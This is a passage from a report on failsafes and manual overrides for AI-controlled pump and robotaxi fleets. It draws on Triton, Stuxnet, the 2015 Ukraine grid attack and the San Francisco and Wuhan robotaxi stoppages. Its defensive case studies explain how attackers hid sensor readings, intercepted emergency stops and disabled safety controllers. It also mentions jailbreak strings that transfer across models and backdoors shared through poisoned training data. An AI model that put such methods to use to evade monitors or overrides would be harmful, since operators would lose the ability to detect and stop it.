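A limit on one pump also can't prevent harm from many pumps acting together. If 10,000 pumps, all within their own limits, each increased their power use by 15 kilowatts in the same second, demand on the grid would jump by 150 megawatts. The company could reduce this danger by letting the model change a pump's speed by no more than 10 percentage points a minute, so that going from 40% to 90% would take five minutes. The rule should apply only to the model's commands, so that the backup can still slow the pump in two seconds.

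### Checking that the backup is independent

A backup that looks separate on a diagram can still depend on the same parts as the AI. The company should list everything the two share and check whether one bad update could disable both.

| Shared part | How both could fail | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Code and processor | The update overwrites the limits or uses up all the processor's time | Put the backup on its own small processor, or use a relay |
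| Sensors | One false pressure reading misleads both | Give the backup its own pressure sensor |
| Power | The AI controller fails and takes the backup's power supply with it | Give the backup its own supply, and use a relay that hands it control if the AI controller loses power |
| Network | An intruder who reaches one can reach the other | Keep the backup off the network, or let it only send data |
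| Update account | One stolen password changes both | Allow changes to the backup only at the pump, with a physical key |
| Motor drive | The update changes the drive's settings so that it ignores the backup | Lock those settings against the AI controller |

The motor drive, the electronics that set the motor's speed, is easy to overlook, but even a perfect backup is useless if the drive no longer responds to it.

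Keeping backups out of the update account's reach probably matters most for a fleet. Suppose an attacker uses a stolen update account to send a bad model to 10,000 pumps, and each pump's backup has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the backups fail independently, about 100 pumps have no protection. If the stolen account can also change the backups, all 10,000 may have none. The attack does not have to come through the maker's own account. In the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022), US prosecutors allege that between 2012 and 2014 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in genuine updates from makers of industrial control software, and that by this and other means they infected more than 17,000 devices.

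To test the separation, the company's engineers could take one pump in a laboratory, install the most harmful update they can write, and see whether the backup still takes over. They should also trip the pressure switch at every site about once a year, because otherwise no one would notice a broken switch until it was needed.

Buyers can also ask for some of these protections. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to systems without AI, and to have contracts that let the operator disable AI features. The agencies also warn that AI systems may not meet the plants' strict safety standards, which is another reason to keep AI out of the backup.

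### The attack on a Saudi refinery's safety system

In 2017, intruders got into the safety system itself at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Its safety controllers were Triconex units made by Schneider Electric, and the malicious software became known as Triton.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the events from public reports. By May 2017, the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. They stole administrator passwords, used them to get into an engineering computer in the plant's control system, and from there reached the safety controllers. The plant's safety system was separate, but the intruders could reach it because the networks were connected and they had stolen accounts.

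On 2 June, Triton accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery stopped for a week. Schneider Electric's engineers blamed a mechanical fault. The intruders stayed in the network for two more months, until six controllers shut the plant down on 4 August. That shutdown lasted ten days and cost the refinery about $938,000 in revenue. Investigators then found the malicious software.

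Nobody was hurt, partly because of the intruders' mistakes. Bugs in Triton caused the shutdown, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). When a check comparing the redundant processors' copies of the program failed, the controllers put the plant into its safe state. E&E News, which interviewed people close to the investigation in 2019, reported that the intruders probably had not meant to cause a shutdown and wanted to keep their access for later.

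The US Department of Justice alleges that the intruders designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. It charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, but the indictment does not prove the allegations.

ICS-CERT points out that disabling a safety system does no damage as long as the plant runs properly. People are in danger when the plant and its safety system fail at the same time. At Petro Rabigh, investigators concluded that the intruders had also broken into the control system, so they might have been able to cause a dangerous condition and keep the safety system from responding. In the pump company's case, a malicious model would already cause the dangerous condition, so the attacker would only need to disable the backup.

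A simple physical control could have made Triton much harder to install. Each Triconex controller has a key switch and accepts new programs only when the key is in the "program" position. The intruders could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in that position, E&E News reported. The FBI recommends auditing the keys regularly and showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. It also advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks and send data out only through one-way gateways.

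ICS-CERT cautions that none of these measures is a complete solution, partly because many plants have to reprogram their safety controllers fairly often. A key on every pump would also be expensive to use, because changing one limit would mean sending a technician to all 10,000 sites. The company should therefore base the limits on what the pipes can withstand, which rarely changes, and leave finer adjustments to the model.

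Triton worked on only one controller model with a small range of software versions. The security company Dragos, which named the malware Trisis, concluded in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that other Schneider Electric customers were probably in no immediate danger. The FBI agrees that Triton was highly specific but warns that attackers could design something similar for other brands. An attacker might therefore have to do the work several times to attack a fleet with several kinds of controller, provided that the different kinds have different weaknesses.

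### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would make different mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the machine runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar signals to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it through a million random tests. They compared the answers with those of another program they had already tested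 extensively.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, we would expect only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the most experienced programmer's version shared several with other versions. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong.

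Even so, their counts show that having several versions would have helped. On average, a program failed on about 700 tests in a million. In a group of three programs chosen at random, two or more would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about one if failures were independent. A single program would therefore fail about 19 times as often as a majority vote of three, compared with about 640 times as often if failures were independent.

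The programs were short, with 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would hold for other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. But critics would have difficulty proving that programs for critical systems fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot show this at the extremely low failure rates such systems need, because any realistic number of tests would produce too few failures to count.

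Two versions can still reveal a problem, even if neither can be trusted to correct the other. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. A pump could similarly switch to the simple controller whenever two models recommended very different speeds.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made writing programs much cheaper, and people are again experimenting with multiple versions, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one language model writes all the versions, they could share the same flaws. Using models from different companies might not prevent this.

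*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, run by Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

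Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. They also cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that found more capable models make more similar mistakes.

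Random guessing is a weak baseline because exam writers include wrong answers that look plausible, so some of the agreement probably comes from the questions. The percentages also do not show how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters most for a backup. None of these models controlled equipment, but if the pattern holds for control models, buying the two best ones might give less protection than buying two that differ more.

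Kim and colleagues also found that a language model grading other models' answers overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A second AI monitoring the pump could likewise approve a bad speed that it would have chosen itself.

Some attacks also work on several models. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture that fooled one image classifier often fooled others, including some trained on different pictures. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open language models to find strings of text that bypassed the models' safeguards. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers could not inspect, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2.

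These attacks change a model's input. If an intruder instead edits the weights of one model, the other model is unchanged. Both could still contain the same backdoor if they were trained on the same poisoned data or started from the same published model.

### One supplier or two

Suppose each supplier of pump models has a 1% chance per year of sending a malicious update that disables every pump using its model. The company could use one supplier for all 10,000 pumps, or two suppliers for 5,000 each.

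| Arrangement | Chance of losing any pumps | Chance of losing all 10,000 | Average number lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Two suppliers with nothing in common | 2% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Two suppliers that share half their risk | 1.5% | 0.5% | 100 |

A second supplier makes an attack on part of the fleet more likely and an attack on the whole fleet less likely, but it does not reduce the average loss. This is worthwhile if losing 10,000 pumps would be far more than twice as bad as losing 5,000, for example because the company has spare controllers for only half the fleet. The advantage shrinks quickly if the suppliers share a weakness. With a beta factor of 50%, meaning that half the risk is shared, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls only by half.

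The trade-off is better at a station with two pumps, either of which could supply the town. Using two unrelated suppliers instead of one cuts the town's yearly chance of losing both pumps to a malicious update from 1% to 0.01%, and no other town is worse off.

A second supplier also means another company to vet, another update channel to protect, and a second set of tests for every release. Carcano (2018) warns in *TRITON*, a presentation on the Saudi attack, that using several vendors in the safety layer increases risk. Knight and Leveson note that extra components can make a system less reliable, and that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software. They expected engineers to duplicate only the most critical functions.

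Before paying for a second model, the company should compare both suppliers' records of where their models came from. If both models started from the same published model or run on the same libraries, much of the money would be wasted. A simple controller and a spring-loaded valve would probably protect each pump better, because they share no training data or software with the AI. They also cost less than developing another model.

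## Giving people a manual override that works for a whole fleet

The automatic backups on each pump would not trigger if a bad model kept the pressure just above their lower limit, so someone at the utility would have to notice the weak flow and take the pump out of the model's control. A hand switch is enough for one pump, but it is harder to give people an override that works on thousands of devices on the same morning, especially if each device needs help from the same small team.

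### Four kinds of override

| Override | On a robotaxi | On a water pump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the device | The car brakes or pulls over | The motor switches off | Stopping may do harm itself |
| Take over its controls | A technician or firefighter drives it | An operator sets the speed by hand | Every device needs a trained person |
| Switch to simpler automation | A basic program drives the car to the roadside | The simple controller aims for a steady 5 bar | The simpler program must already be on the device, where the update can't change it |
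| Disconnect it locally | A technician cuts the driving computer off from the steering and brakes | An operator unplugs the AI controller from the motor drive | Something else must be ready to run the equipment |

If one operator can run four pumps by hand, 10,000 pumps would need 2,500 operators on every shift. A single command can switch all the pumps to simpler automation, so the pump company should normally try that first. If a controller does not carry out the command, an operator can disconnect it on site.

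A manual override has to bypass the software it overrules. If the stop button is on the AI controller's touch screen, a malicious update can disable the button. The company's engineers should trace the path from each button to the motor and check that no part of that path runs software that a model update can change.

Remote advice is not an override, although companies sometimes present it as human oversight. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that when a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it asks a remote worker, who gives advice but does not take control. The car's software still decides whether to follow the advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raises the possibility that a car might reject everything its remote helpers recommend.

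### Why stopping is not always safe

On a motorway, a driver at 110 km/h needs nearly 100 metres to stop, so a car that halts in its lane can cause a crash within seconds. The car's safe state is usually to be stopped on the hard shoulder or beyond the next exit, so some part of it must still be able to steer. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its journey.

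Smith has argued for four years that the standard definition of this term needs a minimum requirement. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3, which relies on a person to take over when asked, rather than level 4, which doesn't need a human to step in.

People have more time to respond when a water pump fails, because a full tank can supply the town for hours. The pump's usual safe state is a steady, moderate speed, but after a pipe bursts, it may be better to turn the pump off, and someone who can see the street is best placed to decide.

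A ventilator can't safely stop if its patient can't breathe alone. Its safe state is to keep giving breaths at a rate and volume that clinicians chose beforehand, and to sound an alarm while a nurse fetches a hand-squeezed bag. No single setting would suit a whole fleet, because a breath sized for an adult could injure a child's lungs. Each ventilator would have to store its own patient's settings somewhere an update could not reach.

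A company that makes several kinds of device should choose the override for each kind separately, rather than give them all the same "stop" command. It should write down what happens in the first ten seconds, ten minutes and ten hours that each kind is without the AI, and base the choice on that.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark.

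Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the remote staff fell behind.

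Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning some cars to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual number. At 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up the work of parking the cars or calling them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

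The city's emergency staff struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road.

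Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports his view. Suspending service earlier would have kept cars from starting new trips into the dark area, although those already there would still have needed somewhere to park.

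### What the San Francisco numbers count

The published figures seem to contradict each other. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars.

The figure of 1,500 almost certainly counts stops rather than cars, which explains the difference. California's regulator counts a stop when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and can't continue without outside help. According to the company's filing, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 p.m., and they logged 1,593 stops, or about 1.9 per car. Some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

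Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals and that some were ordinary waits, such as in a congested merge. But the count leaves out waits shorter than two minutes.

The accounts agree more closely on how many cars someone had to collect. SFCTA counted at least 63 manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved cars in two instances. Waymo reported in its filing that in over 96% of the stops the car drove on by itself, and that the rest needed retrieval, including some cars parked out of the way. The SFCTA count of 63 is just under 4% of 1,593, so the accounts agree to within a car or two.

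Nobody outside Waymo knows how long its cars blocked traffic. At two minutes each, 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours, but the true total could be many times that. Waymo declined to give the total at a city hearing in March 2026. It had also refused at first to reveal the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed that number three weeks later.

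### How quickly a help desk falls behind

Remote staff can seem sufficient every day and still fail in an emergency. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 40 helpers, and each helper can clear two requests a minute, for a total of 80. On a normal day each car sends about one request an hour. That makes about 13 requests a minute, which seven helpers could handle.

Then the traffic lights fail, and every car starts asking once every five minutes:

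800 ÷ 5 = 160 requests a minute
40 × 2 = 80 answers a minute

The backlog grows by 80 a minute. At that rate, all 800 cars would be waiting after ten minutes.

In practice the growth would slow, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If B cars are waiting, the other 800 − B send (800 − B) ÷ 5 requests a minute. The backlog stops growing when that rate falls to 80, which happens at B = 400. After ten minutes about 346 cars would be waiting. The number would then level off at 400, so half the fleet would be standing still at any moment, and each request would take about five minutes to clear.

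The company could double its staff to 80 or halve the number of requests so that 40 helpers can handle them. Waymo has done more to reduce requests than to add staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals sets off an internal alert. Waymo also says it has improved staffing for major incidents, but it gave the city no numbers.

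At the March hearing, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, as KQED reported. Waymo said it could add helpers when demand rose. That helps if demand climbs over several hours, but in the example above a backlog of 250 cars would form in the first five minutes.

Helpers should also free the car at the front of a jam, or one in the path of an ambulance, before answering other requests. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If helpers answer requests strictly in order, they may spend time on a car that can't move until another one does.

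The pump company has the same problem with its telephone line. Suppose 2,000 utilities call on the morning of a bad update, and 20 staff answer the calls, each taking ten minutes per call. Together they can take 120 calls an hour, so the last utility would wait about 17 hours. The company should print the override instructions on each pump.

### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer said there were at least 100, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out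 into heavy traffic, and local media said a few stayed inside for nearly two hours.

Passengers had mixed success getting help. One pressed the emergency button and reached customer service within seconds. Another said the system cut off several of his emergency calls and he had to ring the hotline more than 20 times, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. Police said nobody was injured.

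Police said the next day that they suspected a "system failure", a term too vague to identify the fault, and officials have given no other cause. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This explanation fits what passengers saw, and a customer-service worker had told one of them that the network was at fault, but the article gave no source for the explanation. It also reported several rear-end collisions. City transport officials had promised in April to publish their findings. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

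The government still reacted strongly. Three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Regulators also stopped issuing permits, so no company could add robotaxis, start a test project or expand to a new city.

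The national review ended in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go restarted in parts of outer Wuhan in August, after a four-month halt. A fault at one company had held back all its competitors, even though none of their cars had stalled that night.

### What an attacker could add

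Nobody has presented evidence that either stoppage was an attack. The San Francisco stoppage has a well-documented innocent explanation, but the cause of the Wuhan stoppage is still described too vaguely for outsiders to judge.

The San Francisco blackout is the better evidence about people. Each car's caution was reasonable, but hundreds of cars depended on one group of helpers, who became a common cause of failure. A malicious update could cause the same overload by making every car request help repeatedly. The effects could be worse than in the blackout, when the cars' software was sound and the company could still reach them. Most of those stops ended when a car got its answer and drove on. If the software had been malicious, Waymo might have had to collect all 829 cars, about 13 times as many as its crews and the city's first responders moved.

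The Wuhan case is more relevant to an attack on the servers. If the press account is right, a lost connection was enough to halt cars across the city, with no change to the model that drives them. Someone who broke into those servers could cause the same stoppage at a time of their choosing, and repeat it once the cars were moving again. Nobody has published why the connection failed, so defenders can't judge from this case how difficult such an attack would be.

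Makers sometimes deliberately design a device to shut down when it stops receiving a regular signal from them, called a *heartbeat*. This protects against a device that nobody can reach, but it also means that a network failure shuts down every device that loses the signal. A pump that loses the heartbeat should only switch to the simple controller. A car could finish crossing the junction and look for a place to park.

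### An override that works at the site

People at the site may have to act without the maker's help. The maker's network could be down or under the attacker's control, and its phone line could be busy, as it was in San Francisco. Smith also asks what would have happened if the blackout had disabled all wireless communication, which would have cut the cars off from remote help.

The company could fit the pump with a switch that has positions for AI, a simple controller and hand control. The switch should act directly on the wiring to the motor drive and need no password, app or phone signal. An operator who knows how to run the pump by hand could then switch from the AI to either of the other positions in a few seconds.

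Fitting such a switch to a robotaxi is harder because the people nearby are usually unfamiliar with it. San Francisco firefighters can call Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a stalled car. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the March hearing that they can't always get through and that the operator sometimes can't move the car, so firefighters have to move it themselves. By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but the city and the company agree that these crews are now relied on too much. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

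It would be reasonable to give responders a quick way to move the one car that blocks them, and to have the company keep enough crews to move the rest. The responders' method should work without a call. It could be a physical key that puts the car in neutral or lets someone drive it at walking pace.

A thief will eventually get hold of such a key, but the harm would be limited because they would have to walk up to each car and could move only one at a time. A local override can therefore put ease of use ahead of strong security, particularly if the car records every use and alerts the company.

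### When the display is wrong

An override is useless if nobody knows it's needed. The best-known example of a hidden attack is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it.

Stuxnet infected the industrial controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, which are tall, fast-spinning tubes that separate two forms of uranium. The German security researcher Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop while it changed the pressure inside the machines. Operators saw normal readings on their screens. The controller's program received the same false readings, so its automatic protections didn't trigger either. A later version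 changed the centrifuges' speed instead. Outside analysts estimate that the plant had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, and its engineers seem to have spent months looking for faults in the equipment.

The operators had little reason to intervene, because their readings came through the controllers that the attackers had altered. Even if they had tried to stop the machines, they might have failed. Langner found that the plant's own control program had no effect on the equipment during an attack, and researchers at the security company Symantec described how Stuxnet intercepted the emergency stop.

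A malicious pump model could go unnoticed in the same way if the AI controller also supplied the numbers on the operator's screen. The pump company can prevent this by fitting the pipe with a cheap mechanical pressure gauge, which has no software to alter. For staff who watch many pumps from an office, the separate pressure sensor used to monitor rollouts could also raise an alarm when its reading differs from the controller's by more than, say, 0.3 bar. Software can also look for readings that repeat exactly, because real sensors are always slightly noisy. An attacker could defeat that check by adding noise, but would find it much harder to change the reading on a mechanical gauge.

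Complaints are another source of information that the attacker doesn't control. If ten households report weak pressure while the screen shows 5 bar, the operator should believe the households and check the gauge in person.

### Protecting the command that stops everything

The maker also needs a way to act on the whole fleet at once, since staff can't visit 10,000 pumps in a morning. But a command that can stop every device is an attractive target, because anyone who stole it could disable the fleet without tampering with the model.

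The best protection is to make the command do little harm when someone misuses it. The pump company's command should switch the pumps to the simple controller, not turn them off. If an attacker sent it, the pumps would use more electricity for a few days, but the towns would still have water. A robotaxi company could order its cars to pull over and park a group at a time over ten minutes, so that they don't all brake together. Waymo gave a gentler order of this kind during the blackout, telling its cars to park and then bringing them back to the depots in waves.

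The override command has to reach a part of the device that a bad update can't change. This conflicts with the advice to keep the backup off the network. One compromise is a small, separate receiver that can only hand control to the simple controller. It can't change any limits. It also can't hand control back, so a person has to do that with the switch at the pump. A false alarm would therefore require a short visit from each utility.

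The company must also decide how many people have to approve the command. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one person's credentials, and each person on duty has a 90% chance of responding within a minute. If these chances are independent, the options compare as follows:

| People who must approve | Chance that an attacker can send the command | Chance that staff can't send it within a minute |
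|---|---|---|
| Any one of six | 26% | 0.0001% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Any three of six | 0.2% | 0.13% |

Requiring approval from three of six people makes the command both harder to steal and easier to send than requiring two of three, but six people must be on duty at all hours. Shared weaknesses would undermine this rule too. If all six log in through a system that is down 1% of the time, the chance of a delay can't fall below 1%, whatever the approval rule.

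Small commands don't need this much protection. A single worker should be able to park one car or switch a dozen pumps immediately, because the harm from a mistake is small and a delay could kill someone. The system should keep a running total of devices affected and require more approvals as it grows, so that an attacker with one stolen account can't work through the fleet a dozen pumps at a time. For example, after 50 pumps in an hour, the next order could require approval from three people.

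The right balance also depends on the device. When a car is driving towards a crowd, a minute's delay is too long, so each car needs an emergency stop that one person can use immediately. A pump company whose tanks hold several hours' supply has time to spend five minutes checking that an order is genuine.

### What guidance and rules ask for

The joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies advises operators to build failsafe mechanisms that let an AI system "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". It also advises them to document how to bypass or replace the AI, and to include those steps in their existing safety procedures and plans for responding to attacks. Where AI changes the logic that controls equipment, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person can step in. At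 Natanz, separate sensors might have exposed the false readings.

They also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines, so that an investigator could tell whether the model or a member of staff had slowed the pump. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data to outside systems but nobody outside has permanent access. A remote stop command needs some inbound access, which is another reason to restrict it to a single action.

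The failsafe advice is for plant operators and sets no response times or staffing levels. An operator could follow all of it and still wait 17 hours on the phone if 2,000 others needed help from the same supplier. The pump company would have to plan for that many calls itself, or its customers could require a maximum waiting time in their contracts.

Rules for driverless cars are more specific, but they differ from place to place. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Gioino. California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, required companies to have a telephone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. During the blackout, a dispatcher had waited more than 50 minutes. The law also requires the cars to respect digital boundaries around emergency scenes.

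But a quick answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move, as the San Francisco firefighters found. At the March hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, which would keep cars away without anyone phoning. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University sees the blackout as evidence that regulators need to control how companies use remote operators, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The industry has since published voluntary advice on training and assessing these operators in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026). Better training may help operators answer each request faster, but the staffing calculation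 shows that the number of operators and the number of requests matter at least as much.

China regulates the cars more directly. Its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It specifies when and how a car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reported that a draft completed in June required the car to handle the situation by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance. If the final wording kept that requirement, it would address the failure the press described in Wuhan.

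Shanghai has gone further on staffing, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it isn't authoritative. Under rules for test and demonstration vehicles that took effect on 30 October 2026, a company must send staff to a stuck driverless car within 15 minutes. The company normally needs one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval. At one to three, a fleet of 800 cars would need 267 officers. If each cleared two requests a minute, they could handle 534 a minute, more than three times the number in the blackout example. Employing that many officers would remove much of the saving from having no driver, so companies will probably press for looser ratios as their fleets grow.

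These rules seem to assume that the car's software hasn't been compromised. They would help with a blackout or a broken connection, but a malicious update could also corrupt the software that performs the minimum-risk manoeuvre. Then neither a remote officer nor a 30-second telephone line could make the car pull over. Regulators could close this gap by requiring a stop mechanism that updates to the driving software can't alter, and by testing it with that software switched off. They may soon have a chance to add this requirement to the UN rules for automated driving. In November 2026, China, the United States, the European Union and four other governments proposed starting work on amendments to those rules, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

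## Running without the AI and restoring the fleet

A hand switch takes a pump out of the model's control in seconds, but repairing the fleet may take weeks, and towns need water the whole time. After a bad update, the utilities would have to run their pumps without the AI while the pump company worked out which software it could still trust. Both jobs require preparation, because nobody can train operators or order thousands of spare controllers on the day of the failure.

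| What must exist | At a pumping station | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Someone on every shift who can run the pump by hand | Ask whoever is on duty tonight to do it |
| Local controls | A switch and a pressure gauge that need neither the network nor the AI controller | Unplug both, then run the pump |
| Paper procedures | A printed page with the usual speed for each hour, the tank's limits and phone numbers | Give it to an operator who has never seen it |
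| Spare parts | A controller with clean software, stored offline | Install it and start the pump |
| Practice | A few hours of hand running every season | Compare the station's log with the staff list |

Staff are usually the hardest resource to find. A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A utility with three operators could run a pump by hand for a day or two, but not for a month. It should let the simple controller run as many pumps as possible and keep its staff for the stations where that fails.

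### The attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, staff at Ukrainian electricity companies watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how intruders took over the control-room computers and opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect customers to the grid. Three regional companies lost control of their equipment within about half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The US government later blamed Russian state hackers.

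The intruders also tried to prevent repairs. They changed passwords, erased computers, cut a control centre's backup power and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. They also corrupted the firmware of the converters that pass commands from the control room to the substations. The converters could not be recovered, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Without the converters, the companies could not have closed the breakers remotely even if their computers had worked.

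After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attack affected more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). E&E News reported that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* adds that the crews were used to working by hand after lightning strikes and equipment failures. Lee and Conway, who wrote that paper and helped investigate the attack, think people often mistake the quick recovery for a success of cyber defence.

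Remote control took far longer to restore. The companies were still operating substations by hand more than two months later, and according to Lee and Conway, they went without automation for almost a year. They had to replace equipment and could not trust their networks enough to resume normal operation. A recovery plan that covers only the first night would therefore leave out most of the work.

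The companies were also lucky that the day was unusually warm for December, with highs above 10 °C in much of the country. Hospitals already had generators because power cuts were common.

### Could a more automated grid do the same?

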